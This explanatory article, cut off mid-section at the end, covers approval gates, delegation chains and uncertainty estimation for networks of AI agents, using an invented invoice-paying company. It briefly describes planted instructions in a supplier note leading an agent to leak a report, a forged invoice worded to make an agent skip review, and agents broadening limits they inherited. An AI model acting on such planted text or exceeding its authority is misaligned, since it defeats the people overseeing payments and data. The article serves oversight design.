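# Human intervention points and uncertainty checks in networks of AI agents

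## Agent networks, delegation chains and the ways a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and observes the result. Agents that exchange information or give one another work form an agent network. In a network, an action like sending an email or moving money can happen several steps away from the person who asked for it.

Two kinds of safeguard keep people in control of agents' actions. An intervention point is a place in the work where a person can approve, correct, pause, stop or undo it. In an uncertainty check, an agent or the software around it estimates how likely the next action is to be wrong before the agent takes it. Both exist because agents act faster than people can read, so someone has to choose which few actions a person reviews.

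### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back as new input. The scaffold is further software that gives the model tools, memory and access to other services.

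Suppose a single agent receives an unpaid invoice. The model first outputs a command to open the attached PDF, and the harness opens it and returns the text. The next command searches the supplier list. If the search finds nothing, the model might output another search command with a different spelling of the supplier's name. The loop continues until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished.

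Nobody writes an agent's sequence of steps in advance, whereas in a workflow a language model fills in one or more steps of a fixed procedure. A reviewer can read through every path of a simple workflow before it runs. A general-purpose agent has too many possible paths to list, so some of the checking has to happen while it is running.

The harness is the natural place for that checking because the model's actions pass through it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around agents, explains that operators can attach their own code to events in the loop, such as a tool call, a file write or the creation of another agent. The review also treats autonomy as a setting of the harness, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. The same model can therefore run with a person confirming every step or with nobody watching.

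### Dividing a task and delegating it

At a hypothetical company, a finance officer tells an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents, to pay the day's invoices. The orchestrator passes the work to three sub-agents. A reading agent extracts the supplier, amount and bank details from each invoice. A supplier-matching agent compares these details with the company's records. A payment agent sends the money.

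The numbers are invented too, and round so that the arithmetic stays easy:

- The agents handle 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, or about one every 29 seconds.
- A person takes five minutes to check an invoice. At $60 an hour, each check costs $5.
- A wrong payment costs the company $200 on average.

Checking everything would take just over 83 hours (5,000 minutes) a day, which would require more than ten full-time people and cost $5,000.

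*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation is more than division of labour because it also assigns authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome. The invoice company divides its job into reading, matching and paying. The reading agent receives work but almost no authority, and if it misreads an amount, no money has been paid yet. The payment agent receives the power to spend. A diagram would show the three sub-agents as identical boxes, and a manager who planned oversight from it would watch them equally despite their different authority.

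The finance officer is the principal, the person on whose authority the agents act. The path from the officer through the orchestrator to the payment agent is a delegation chain, and each message and set of data that one agent passes to the next is a handoff. Chains can grow during the work. If the matching agent cannot find a supplier, it might create a search agent to look for the supplier's bank details online. The officer would then depend on an agent that nobody had told them about.

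Tomašev and colleagues consider the general form of this case, in which agent A delegates to B, and B passes part of the task to C. A has no agreement with C and may have no way to observe it, and B may prefer not to reveal C's identity. They propose a design in which B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, so that A monitors how well B monitors C. A's assurance about C can therefore be no better than B's checking. In the invoice company, the officer would be relying on the matching agent to notice that the search agent had found a fraudster's bank account.

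Instructions also lose content as agents pass them down a chain. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that sub-agents working under an orchestrator generally do not see the whole task. If the officer wrote "pay the invoices, but hold anything from the firm we are in dispute with", and the orchestrator passed on only the first half, the payment agent would have no reason to object. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related weakness using a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They take this zone to cover roughly everything that does not trigger a safety filter in current agents, so a small misunderstanding can pass through every link of a long chain.

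It would be unreasonable to expect the officer to audit an agent four handoffs away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", fixed points in the chain at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human principal to renew its authority. The liability option is hard to picture without a company standing behind the agent to pay. The halt is easier to build, and it puts an intervention point where the chain has grown long, whether or not any single action looks risky. (Limits on what each agent may pass on are the other main remedy.)

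When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, they found that deliberately connected agents were still rare. The main exception was coding assistants that create worker agents for parts of a job. Some customer-facing systems also passed work from one agent to another, but often with only one agent active at a time and the original request passed on in full, which leaves little room for the losses described above. The invented company is therefore somewhat ahead of these firms in connecting agents.

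### Five ways a person can intervene

A person can approve an action before it happens, answer a question during the work, review a result before its release, check a sample of finished work, or stop the work and undo what was done.

**Approving before an action.** An approval gate is an intervention point where work cannot continue until someone approves it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent safeguards, found such gates in 15 production systems, 4 plugins and 5 academic papers. They were the only category in the survey that pauses the agent to wait for a human decision. LangChain, a software library for building agents, lets the reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it, so the finance officer could correct a wrong amount and let the payment go through.

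An approval gate can fail even when the reviewer is attentive. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions, and later requests permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. A reviewer who sees one action at a time will probably approve this, because the user wanted the auditor to get a report and nothing in the request indicates the problem, which lies in the earlier steps.

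The decision also has to take effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), an audit of agent software, found that 7 of 300 paired approvals remained unfinished, so work that someone had authorised did not get done. More seriously, four public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, carried out the protected action after the reviewer answered "Reject". The reviewer then believes the action has been stopped and has no reason to check.

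**Answering a question during the work.** Here the person supplies a missing fact, rather than a verdict as at a gate. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence of plain text. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to send a form instead, the boxes for departure airport and cabin class are visibly empty. The booking agent then stops, and the question goes back up the chain to the contractor, who can answer it in seconds.

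**Reviewing a result before release.** The agents finish their work, and a person reviews the result before it takes effect. For example, the payment agent could assemble the day's payments into one file, which the finance officer reads at four o'clock before it goes to the bank. This is technically an approval gate on the last step, but it lets the officer see all the payments together and notice suspicious combinations, such as two payments to the same supplier that would look harmless separately. The method only works for results that can exist before they have any effect, such as a draft, a change to computer code or a payment file. It doesn't work for a phone call to a supplier, which has its effect as it happens.

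**Sampling finished work.** Checking 50 of the day's 1,000 invoices after payment would cost $250 and take just over four hours. The check comes too late to prevent any wrong payment it finds, though the company may recover some of the money. It gives the officer an estimate of how often the network makes mistakes and, if the company has kept records of the handoffs, some idea of which agent is responsible. None of the other four methods gives the officer a representative view of the actions that nobody looked at.

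**Stopping or undoing.** Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools, roll back actions that are not yet final, and switch to manual operation. Without those powers, a reviewer can only approve or reject whatever arrives next. In a network, stopping the orchestrator must also stop the sub-agents it created, because they can keep running after it shuts down.

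### What an uncertainty check adds

In all five methods, a person exercises judgement. An uncertainty check, by contrast, begins with the agent or its software and may never reach a person. Before each payment, the software might estimate the chance that the bank details are wrong. The payment goes ahead if the estimate is low, but if it is high, the agent might reread the document or pass the decision to a more capable agent or the finance officer. Passing the decision to a person or another agent is called escalation.

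Human intervention points and uncertainty checks are easy to confuse because both can put the same message on the officer's screen. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists three triggers for halting an agent and requesting human input: sensitive data, irreversible operations, and confidence below a threshold. Only the last is an uncertainty check. The other two are rules about the kind of action, and they apply however confident the agent is. For example, a rule that sends every payment above $10,000 to the officer will catch a large payment that the agent is confident about but wrong, which an uncertainty check would miss, but it won't catch a $900 payment that the agent is unsure about.

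The check also depends on an accurate confidence estimate. Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common faults of language models, so a designer needs evidence that the estimates are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the actions given 90% confidence turn out right.

### Three governance settings

How much a person can do at any of these points depends on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort networks into three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them.

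Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in the invoice company as described. The company can put an approval gate in front of any of its agents, read all the handoffs, and shut the whole network down. It doesn't need anyone else's permission to do so, though it may have built these controls badly.

Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which the members agree among themselves or a marketplace sets for them. Suppose the company's suppliers use their own agents on a common trading platform. The finance officer can still stop the payment agent, but cannot inspect or stop a supplier's agent, or take back a commitment the supplier has begun to act on. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, notices the mistake during several days of negotiation, and lowers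 the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, this would be an internal problem. Here, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed. A clearance period, a delay before a deal becomes final, would restore some of the buyer's power to intervene, but the platform has to provide it.

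In open environments, an agent may deal with counterparties whose owners it cannot identify, and no one has the authority to shut down other people's agents or to reverse a failure that has spread across several platforms. The officer can control only the company's own agents, so the remaining options are mostly preventive: restricting what those agents can do and whom they deal with, and treating everything that arrives from outside as untrusted.

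Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the second or third setting by choosing to operate there, but their warning about misclassified systems suggests that the choice can be less deliberate. A company may build its network assuming that each exchange is with a person. If a supplier then hands its billing to an agent, the company has an agent in its network that it does not govern, and it may not be told about the change.

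## Choosing the actions a person must approve

The invoice company can put an approval gate in front of any action, but it doesn't have time to review every one. One person can make 96 checks in an eight-hour day, and the agents handle 1,000 invoices. A designer can allocate those checks in three steps: list every action that changes something outside the network, rate how much damage a mistake would do and how long the damage would last, and then assign each action a kind of intervention.

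### Listing what the agents can change

"Outside the network" here means anywhere beyond the agents' messages and working notes. The company's supplier database counts as outside because staff and other software rely on it. An amount the reading agent has extracted from a PDF doesn't count as outside until another agent acts on it.

The company should draw the list from the agents' permissions, not from their intended tasks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. If the matching agent can write to the supplier database, "change a supplier's bank details" belongs on the list, even if the company only meant the agent to look suppliers up. Drawing up the list will sometimes reveal a permission that an agent doesn't need,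 and removing that permission takes less work than reviewing its use.

Some read-only actions belong on the list too. A search agent that looks up a supplier online sends its search terms to another company's system, and IMDA warns that agents can leak data this way. Creating a new agent also belongs on the list, because the new agent may have its own tools. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose representing the whole application as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, with limits on how the graph may change while the application runs. A designer could then see which agents have a path to the payment tool. Their prototype demonstrates only parts of the design.

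The method fails for an agent that operates an ordinary computer screen and browser, because the agent can do whatever a person could do at that computer and nobody can list all the possible actions. The designer has to restrict the tool or block every action that nobody has rated.

The invoice company's list is short: search the web, email a supplier, add a supplier, change a supplier's bank details, pay a supplier, and create an agent.

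### Rating each action

Tomašev and colleagues describe eleven characteristics of a delegated task. Five of them bear directly on whether a person should approve an action:

- **Criticality** is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes badly.
- **Reversibility** is how far someone can undo the effects. Executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email are their examples of irreversible tasks. Drafting the email or flagging a database entry is reversible.
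- **Verifiability** is how easy and cheap it is to check the outcome.
- **Uncertainty** is the ambiguity about the surroundings, the inputs or the chance of success.
- **Subjectivity** is the extent to which success depends on someone's preference and not on fact.

An action rated easy to verify may not need a person at all, because software can do checks such as confirming that an invoice's lines add up to its total. An action rated hard to verify needs a better-informed reviewer. If a fraudster forges an invoice with a new account number, that number will match the one in the payment request, and an officer who only compares the two will approve the payment. To catch the fraud, the officer has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

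For subjective tasks, asking the person a question works better than requiring their approval. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where the person has to define success through repeated feedback. The agent would learn very little from a rejection alone.

Unlike the other four, uncertainty can vary between two actions that otherwise look the same, for instance when one of two similar invoices is a blurred scan. The designer can therefore fix most of the ratings in advance and leave uncertainty to be checked during the work, when the agent must ask a person if its confidence falls below a set threshold.

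Dayos, a Singapore automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, used a shorter set of ratings. It scored each type of internal IT request on how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a cross-section of these is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, including corrections to data connections, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell from it whether Dayos sorted the requests correctly.

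An agent that reads outside documents shouldn't apply the ratings to its own actions, because a forged invoice could contain the sentence "routine correction, no review needed". AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, therefore recommends deciding by fixed rules. A language model may assess the risk, but its assessment must be checked against the rules. For the invoice company, the rule could be as simple as "any change to the bank-account field goes to a person".

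### Why reversibility often decides

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss *L*, and the company can recover a share *r* of it if someone finds the mistake afterwards. A reviewer who stops the action beforehand saves *L*. A reviewer who finds it later saves *rL*. The advantage of the approval gate is the difference:

(1 − *r*) × *L*

If the payment agent overpays a regular supplier by $900, the supplier will probably credit it against the next invoice, so *r* is close to 1 and a gate adds little except delay. If the $900 goes to a fraudster who empties the account that afternoon, *r* is close to 0. A later review will recover little or none of the money, though it might prevent the next payment.

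The size of the loss still matters. An agent that emails a supplier the same receipt twice can't undo it, but the harm is too small to justify five minutes of a person's time. Criticality helps the company decide whether an action is worth reviewing, and reversibility determines when the review has to happen. An approval gate is the only kind of review that makes the agents wait for each action, so reversibility often determines where the gates go.

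The rating has to account for effects on people outside the company as well as on its software. IMDA points out that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations, as a contract or a sale does. An agent can delete a mistaken purchase order from the company's records in a second, but by then the supplier may have started making the goods.

Reversibility can also expire. The officer can undo a change to a supplier's bank details by typing the old number back in, at no cost, until the next payment goes to the new account. A designer who rated the change as "reversible" would be right at ten in the morning and wrong by the evening. It is safer to rate an action by how long it remains reversible and whether anyone is likely to notice the mistake in that time. (A cancellation window, which delays the final effect, can lengthen that period enough to replace a gate.)

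### What each kind of review can catch

The orchestrator could ask the officer to approve its plan before the day's work starts. If the plan reads "pay every invoice that matches a purchase order", the officer will see that the instruction to hold payments to a firm in dispute has been left out. This check costs $5, or half a cent per invoice. IMDA suggests letting the person edit a plan as well as accept or reject it, so the officer could restore the instruction.

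The plan was written before the agents opened any invoices, so a person reviewing it cannot see that one of them contains a false account number. An agent may also depart from its plan. Approval is more useful if software restricts the agents to what the person approved. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, does this with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a maximum for the total bank transfer. Hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The director doesn't need to approve each salary, but a wrong salary could still go through if the total stays within the maximum.

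**Approving a single action.** The officer sees the actual recipient, amount and account before the money leaves. This method offers the best chance of stopping a particular bad payment, but each check costs $5 and delays the work. A reviewer who sees actions one at a time can also miss a harmful combination, as in the earlier case of the planted instructions and the auditor's report.

An officer who spends half an hour reviewing a file of 1,000 payments before release has 1.8 seconds for each one. That is enough time to notice an unfamiliar name or a total that looks too high, especially if software has sorted the file, but not to compare account numbers with the original invoices.

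Checking a random sample of payments after they are made is a reasonable way to discover a persistent fault but a poor way to stop any particular payment. Suppose ten of a day's 1,000 payments were wrong. A random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. If the same fault continued for a working week, the daily samples would have about a 92% chance of including at least one wrong payment.

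Reviewing only at the end of a chain lets one person look at everything together, but by then the earlier agents may have done harm or altered the evidence the reviewer needs. Suppose the matching agent accepts a forged invoice and overwrites the supplier's account number in the database. When the officer later compares the payment file with the database, the two agree. If the agent had also emailed the fraudster a list of recent orders to "confirm" the change, the officer could not undo that by rejecting the payment file. IMDA gives a similar example from supply chains, where an invented stock figure at one step leads later steps to order too much or too little.

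The gate should therefore come before the earliest action that is hard to undo or that changes a record that later checks depend on. A final review can be enough when the earlier steps produce only drafts. Bank of Singapore comes close to this case, using agents to read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. Although the memo is advisory and people make the final decision, the bank also has people check the agents' assessment of the documents before an error in it can affect the whole memo.

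### Assigning interventions at the invoice company

| Action | Ratings | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | Low criticality; reversible; easy to check against the PDF | No approval; sample afterwards |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | High criticality; reversible only until the next payment; hard to verify from the invoice | Approval gate, with a call to a number already on file |
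| Making a small payment to a known supplier | Low criticality; usually recoverable; easy to match to a purchase order | Review the payment file before release; sample afterwards |
| Making a large payment to a new supplier | High criticality; hard to recover; no payment history for comparison | Approval gate before the payment enters the file |

Suppose that on a typical day 15 invoices involve a change of bank details and 25 others are large payments to new suppliers. The officer then checks 40 invoices, which takes 3.3 hours and costs $200, compared with 83 hours and $5,000 for checking every invoice.

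The other items in the table, half an hour on the payment file and a sample of 50 finished payments, would bring the total to exactly eight hours. That leaves no time for lunch or for calling a supplier again if they don't answer. Cutting the sample to 25 would free about two hours. Requests that arrive together also have to wait. If all 40 came in at nine o'clock, the officer would finish the last one at twenty past twelve, assuming no interruptions.

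Tomašev and colleagues discuss this problem as "span of control", a management research term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They want designers to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. At the invoice company, the number of agents is a poor guide to the human workload, because the same four agents could give a person 40 decisions a day or 1,000, depending on where the gates are.

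Official and commercial lists of risky actions need this kind of refinement. IMDA includes making payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and AWS puts financial transactions in its strictest tier. Following either list literally would send all 1,000 payments to the officer. Elsewhere, IMDA's example of a critical step is a payment above a set amount, which would be more manageable for a busy company.

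A fraudster can get around a limit based on amount by sending six invoices for $5,000 instead of one for $30,000. The company can prevent most of this by counting the total paid to each supplier over a week. AWS recommends combining fixed facts about an action with signals such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. IMDA lists unusual behaviour as a reason to require approval.

The table also needs a row for actions the designer did not list. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no approval policy covers it or when the human supervisor is unreachable. AWS likewise advises normally blocking a request if nobody answers in time. A blocked payment may incur a late fee, so the company still needs a second person who can answer when the officer is away.

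### Approving everything or approving by risk

The best argument for having a person approve every action is that nobody has to predict which ones are dangerous. A risk rating can be wrong, and an attacker who learns the rules can choose actions that don't require approval. Approving everything is also feasible at low volumes. A company with 60 invoices a day could check them all in five hours, and might reasonably do so while it learns where its agents make mistakes.

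At 1,000 invoices a day, one reviewer would have less than 29 seconds for each. AWS argues that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, although it cites no measurements and sells tools for building systems that send only some actions for review. Review can also be expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Pan expects the figure to differ elsewhere, and he accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything.

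Whether selective approval is better depends on where the expensive mistakes are. Suppose again that ten of the day's payments would be wrong, losing an average of $200 each, and that a reviewer notices every wrong payment they see. Checking every payment would cost $5,000 and save $2,000.

Now suppose that one of the ten mistakes is a large payment to a new supplier, which would lose $1,640, and the other nine would lose $40 each. The average loss is still $200. Checking the 40 invoices selected using the table costs $200 and saves $1,640. Checking the other 960 as well would cost another $4,800 and save $360.

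The result reverses if the ratings don't identify the riskier payments. If every mistake costs $200 and mistakes occur at random, 40 checks will find an average of 0.4 wrong payments a day. The company would then spend $200 a day on checks to save $80, which is worse than having no gates.

Approval by risk works only if the ratings identify the costly errors, which the company can test by sampling the payments that nobody approved. If it keeps finding expensive mistakes among small payments to known suppliers, the table is wrong. For the invoice company, approval by risk with a sample of the rest is clearly better than checking everything. For an agent that takes a few actions a week, each of which could ruin someone, it would make more sense to require approval for every action.

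The table should also change with experience. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of authority, from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's scope only where evidence supports its limits on authority, failure detection and ability to recover safely, among other things. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a tested law.

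For actions that recur, a reviewer can approve a pattern once and let later matches through, such as the monthly rent of $4,000 to the landlord's existing account. AWS says each such grant should be tied to a specific command, set of values or resource, and that someone should be able to revoke it. A grant that covers "all payments" would remove the reviewer from the process altogether. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, lets approval of file edits last for one session and approval of a command last permanently within a project. It can still request approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

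### Binding rules and official advice

The EU's AI Act also ties oversight to risk, but it doesn't list the actions that need approval. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

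- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The article does not require a person to approve every action. The closest it comes is requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

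A stop button alone would be weak evidence of compliance, since people must also be able to understand the system well enough to know when to press it. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that an available takeover button does not prove effective control. *Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

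These duties are law but do not apply yet. An amending regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I.

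The invoice network would probably fall outside the high-risk category. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the category covers certain products and their safety components, plus the stand-alone uses in Annex III, with an exemption for some narrow procedural tasks. Paying suppliers is not an obvious fit for the category. The trade body Leaseurope notes that the Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the answer could change if the company also used its agents to decide which individual customers may pay in instalments. Article 14 is aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company could follow it perfectly and still lose a lot of its own money.

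The Singapore government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes the IMDA framework as guidance for organisations. The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which can include high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves. It also recommends regular audits to check whether human oversight still works.

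The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more specialised framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. MAS developed it with financial institutions and technology companies. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR covers what an agent is authorised to do, how to assess a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and which records to keep. Fintech News Singapore adds that the framework sets out how to trigger human review and is aimed at agents that can act on their own, for instance by initiating payments.

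Software alone can assess an action before it happens. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* justifies automatic safeguards on the grounds that financial agents increasingly act faster than people can practically intervene. A bank could therefore have software assess every payment and send only some to a reviewer. Baker McKenzie stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so ignoring it would not in itself break a rule.

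## Measuring how unsure an agent is

The invoice company could rate most of its actions in advance, but it had the software check uncertainty during the work. This requires an estimate of how likely the next action is to be right. Researchers developed most methods for estimating this on language models that answer a single question, and have only recently tested them on agents that take dozens of steps.

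### Four kinds of doubt

Suppose the matching agent is about to link an invoice headed "Northgate" to a supplier record. It could be unsure what the principal wants, whether its facts are right, whether it can do the task, or whether it is authorised to do it.

An instruction such as "hold the large ones" has several reasonable readings, and only the officer knows which is right, so the agent has to ask. A confidence score can sometimes reveal the ambiguity, because the agent may choose a different reading on each run. But if it always takes "large" to mean above $10,000, its confidence will be high even if the officer meant $5,000. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that estimates based only on a model's internal probabilities may miss the context of ambiguous or value-laden requests.

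A score for uncertainty about facts can show that the model doesn't recognise a supplier, but not that the supplier database is out of date, because the agent reads the old record correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) matches each source of doubt to a response: asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, looking something up or deferring when knowledge is missing, and repeating queries or using outside checks when a tool is unreliable. The software can't choose between these responses using a single number that combines all the doubts.

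Confidence scores work best for judging whether an agent can do a task, such as reading a blurred scan. Even then, a low score can have several causes. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) distinguish between a task that most models fail, a model that fails many tasks, and an unlucky attempt at a task the model can usually do. Retrying with the same model is worthwhile only after an unlucky attempt. If the model is weak, a stronger one should be used, and if the task is hard, the agent should stop or ask a person.

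An agent's authorisation is on record, so there is no need to estimate it. Even if the payment agent is 97% confident that it may pay new suppliers, the software should look up the permission. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a catalogue of failures between agents, includes agents that broaden a limit they inherited and agents that misjudge when an approval or its withdrawal takes effect. An agent could make either mistake with complete confidence. The software should look up the permission immediately before the agent acts, in case the officer has withdrawn it since the agent last checked.

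### Calibration and discrimination

A useful estimate of an agent's confidence needs to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the agent succeeds. It also needs discrimination, meaning that it gives right actions higher confidence than wrong ones. An estimate can have either property without the other.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct action has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong actions tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

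Suppose the matching agent makes 100 matches, of which 90 are right, and the company tries three ways of estimating confidence:

| Estimate | Stated confidence | Matches | Right | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 90 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 99% | 80 | 80 | Nearly | 0.94 |
| | 95% | 20 | 10 | No | |
| C | 100% | 80 | 80 | Yes | 0.94 |
| | 50% | 20 | 10 | Yes | |

There are 900 ways to pair a right match with a wrong one. Estimate B ranks 800 of the pairs correctly and ties on the other 100. Counting each tie as half gives (800 + 50) / 900, or 0.94.

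Estimate A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to review, because it gives every match the same score. Estimate B is badly overconfident about its 20 doubtful matches, and a rule to review everything below 90% would send the officer none of them. But the officer could find all ten mistakes by reviewing the 20 lowest-scoring matches, which would cost $100.

If the company has records of past matches, it can turn B into C by replacing "99%" with "100%" and "95%" with "50%". This is called recalibration. It can't turn A into C, because A's scores are all the same.

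Expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, is the average gap between stated and actual success, weighted by the number of matches. It is zero for A and C and about 0.10 for B. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. C scores 0.05, while A and B both score about 0.09, which would make A and B look equally useful if the Brier score were the only measure.

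### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software can record these probabilities for the text of an action and combine them.

Suppose the matching agent writes a supplier number as four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97. Multiplying them gives 0.56, the probability of the whole sequence. This product tends to shrink as actions get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is the fourth root of the product, 0.87. The geometric mean corrects for length but makes the doubtful third token harder to see. Another option is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives at each position.

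For an agent, the software also has to combine the scores from different steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the goal as estimating uncertainty over the whole run, and describes methods that add up the scores or use only the most uncertain step. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found that the way scores are combined can strongly affect the result. They tested five models on four sets of tasks in which an agent uses tools over several turns, including airline, retail and telecom customer service. For one model on the telecom tasks, averaging the sequence probability over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. In their main comparison of such scores, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

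Token probabilities take almost no extra computation if the model's provider makes them available. When they fail, it is usually because they measure how predictable the text is, which may have little to do with whether it is true. If the reading agent copies a fraudster's account number from a forged invoice, it will probably give every digit a probability close to 1, because the digits are on the page.

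### Agreement among repeated answers

The software can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Different wordings of one answer shouldn't count as disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced for question answering in 2023, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

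*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the agent names the supplier ten times, in ten different wordings. Seven mean Northgate Paper and three mean Northgate Print, so the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits, most of it due to phrasing. If all ten meant Northgate Paper, the semantic entropy would be zero.

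Actions are harder to group than sentences because, as Lin and colleagues point out, whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. For example, paying an invoice today is usually equivalent to paying it tomorrow, but not if a discount expires at midnight.

Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times and compared the runs, either by which kinds of action the agent took or by asking another model whether two runs reached the same outcome. These methods were often the best in their tests, but they can't detect a mistake that the agent repeats in every run. Comparing outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.87 for one model on the airline tasks, but only 0.34 for another model on the telecom tasks, where the agent succeeded only 11% of the time and most comparisons were between two failures.

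Three extra runs also roughly quadruple the cost, and the payment agent would have to make them in a test copy of the bank's system. A cheaper version keeps the work so far and repeats only the next action, which is closer to a check before a payment. When Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with one model on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the agent how confident it is. A variant, P(True), is to ask whether the work is correct and read off the probability that the model gives to the answer "True". Either takes one extra call to the model. Bouchard and Chauhan found that self-assessment was the best low-compute method in most settings, but it was not dependable. P(True) scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on one set of tool-use tasks and between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks.

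Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions when asked in a suitable way. Lin and colleagues showed why this result is a poor guide to agents' calibration. They ran two small open models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps per run. At every step, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

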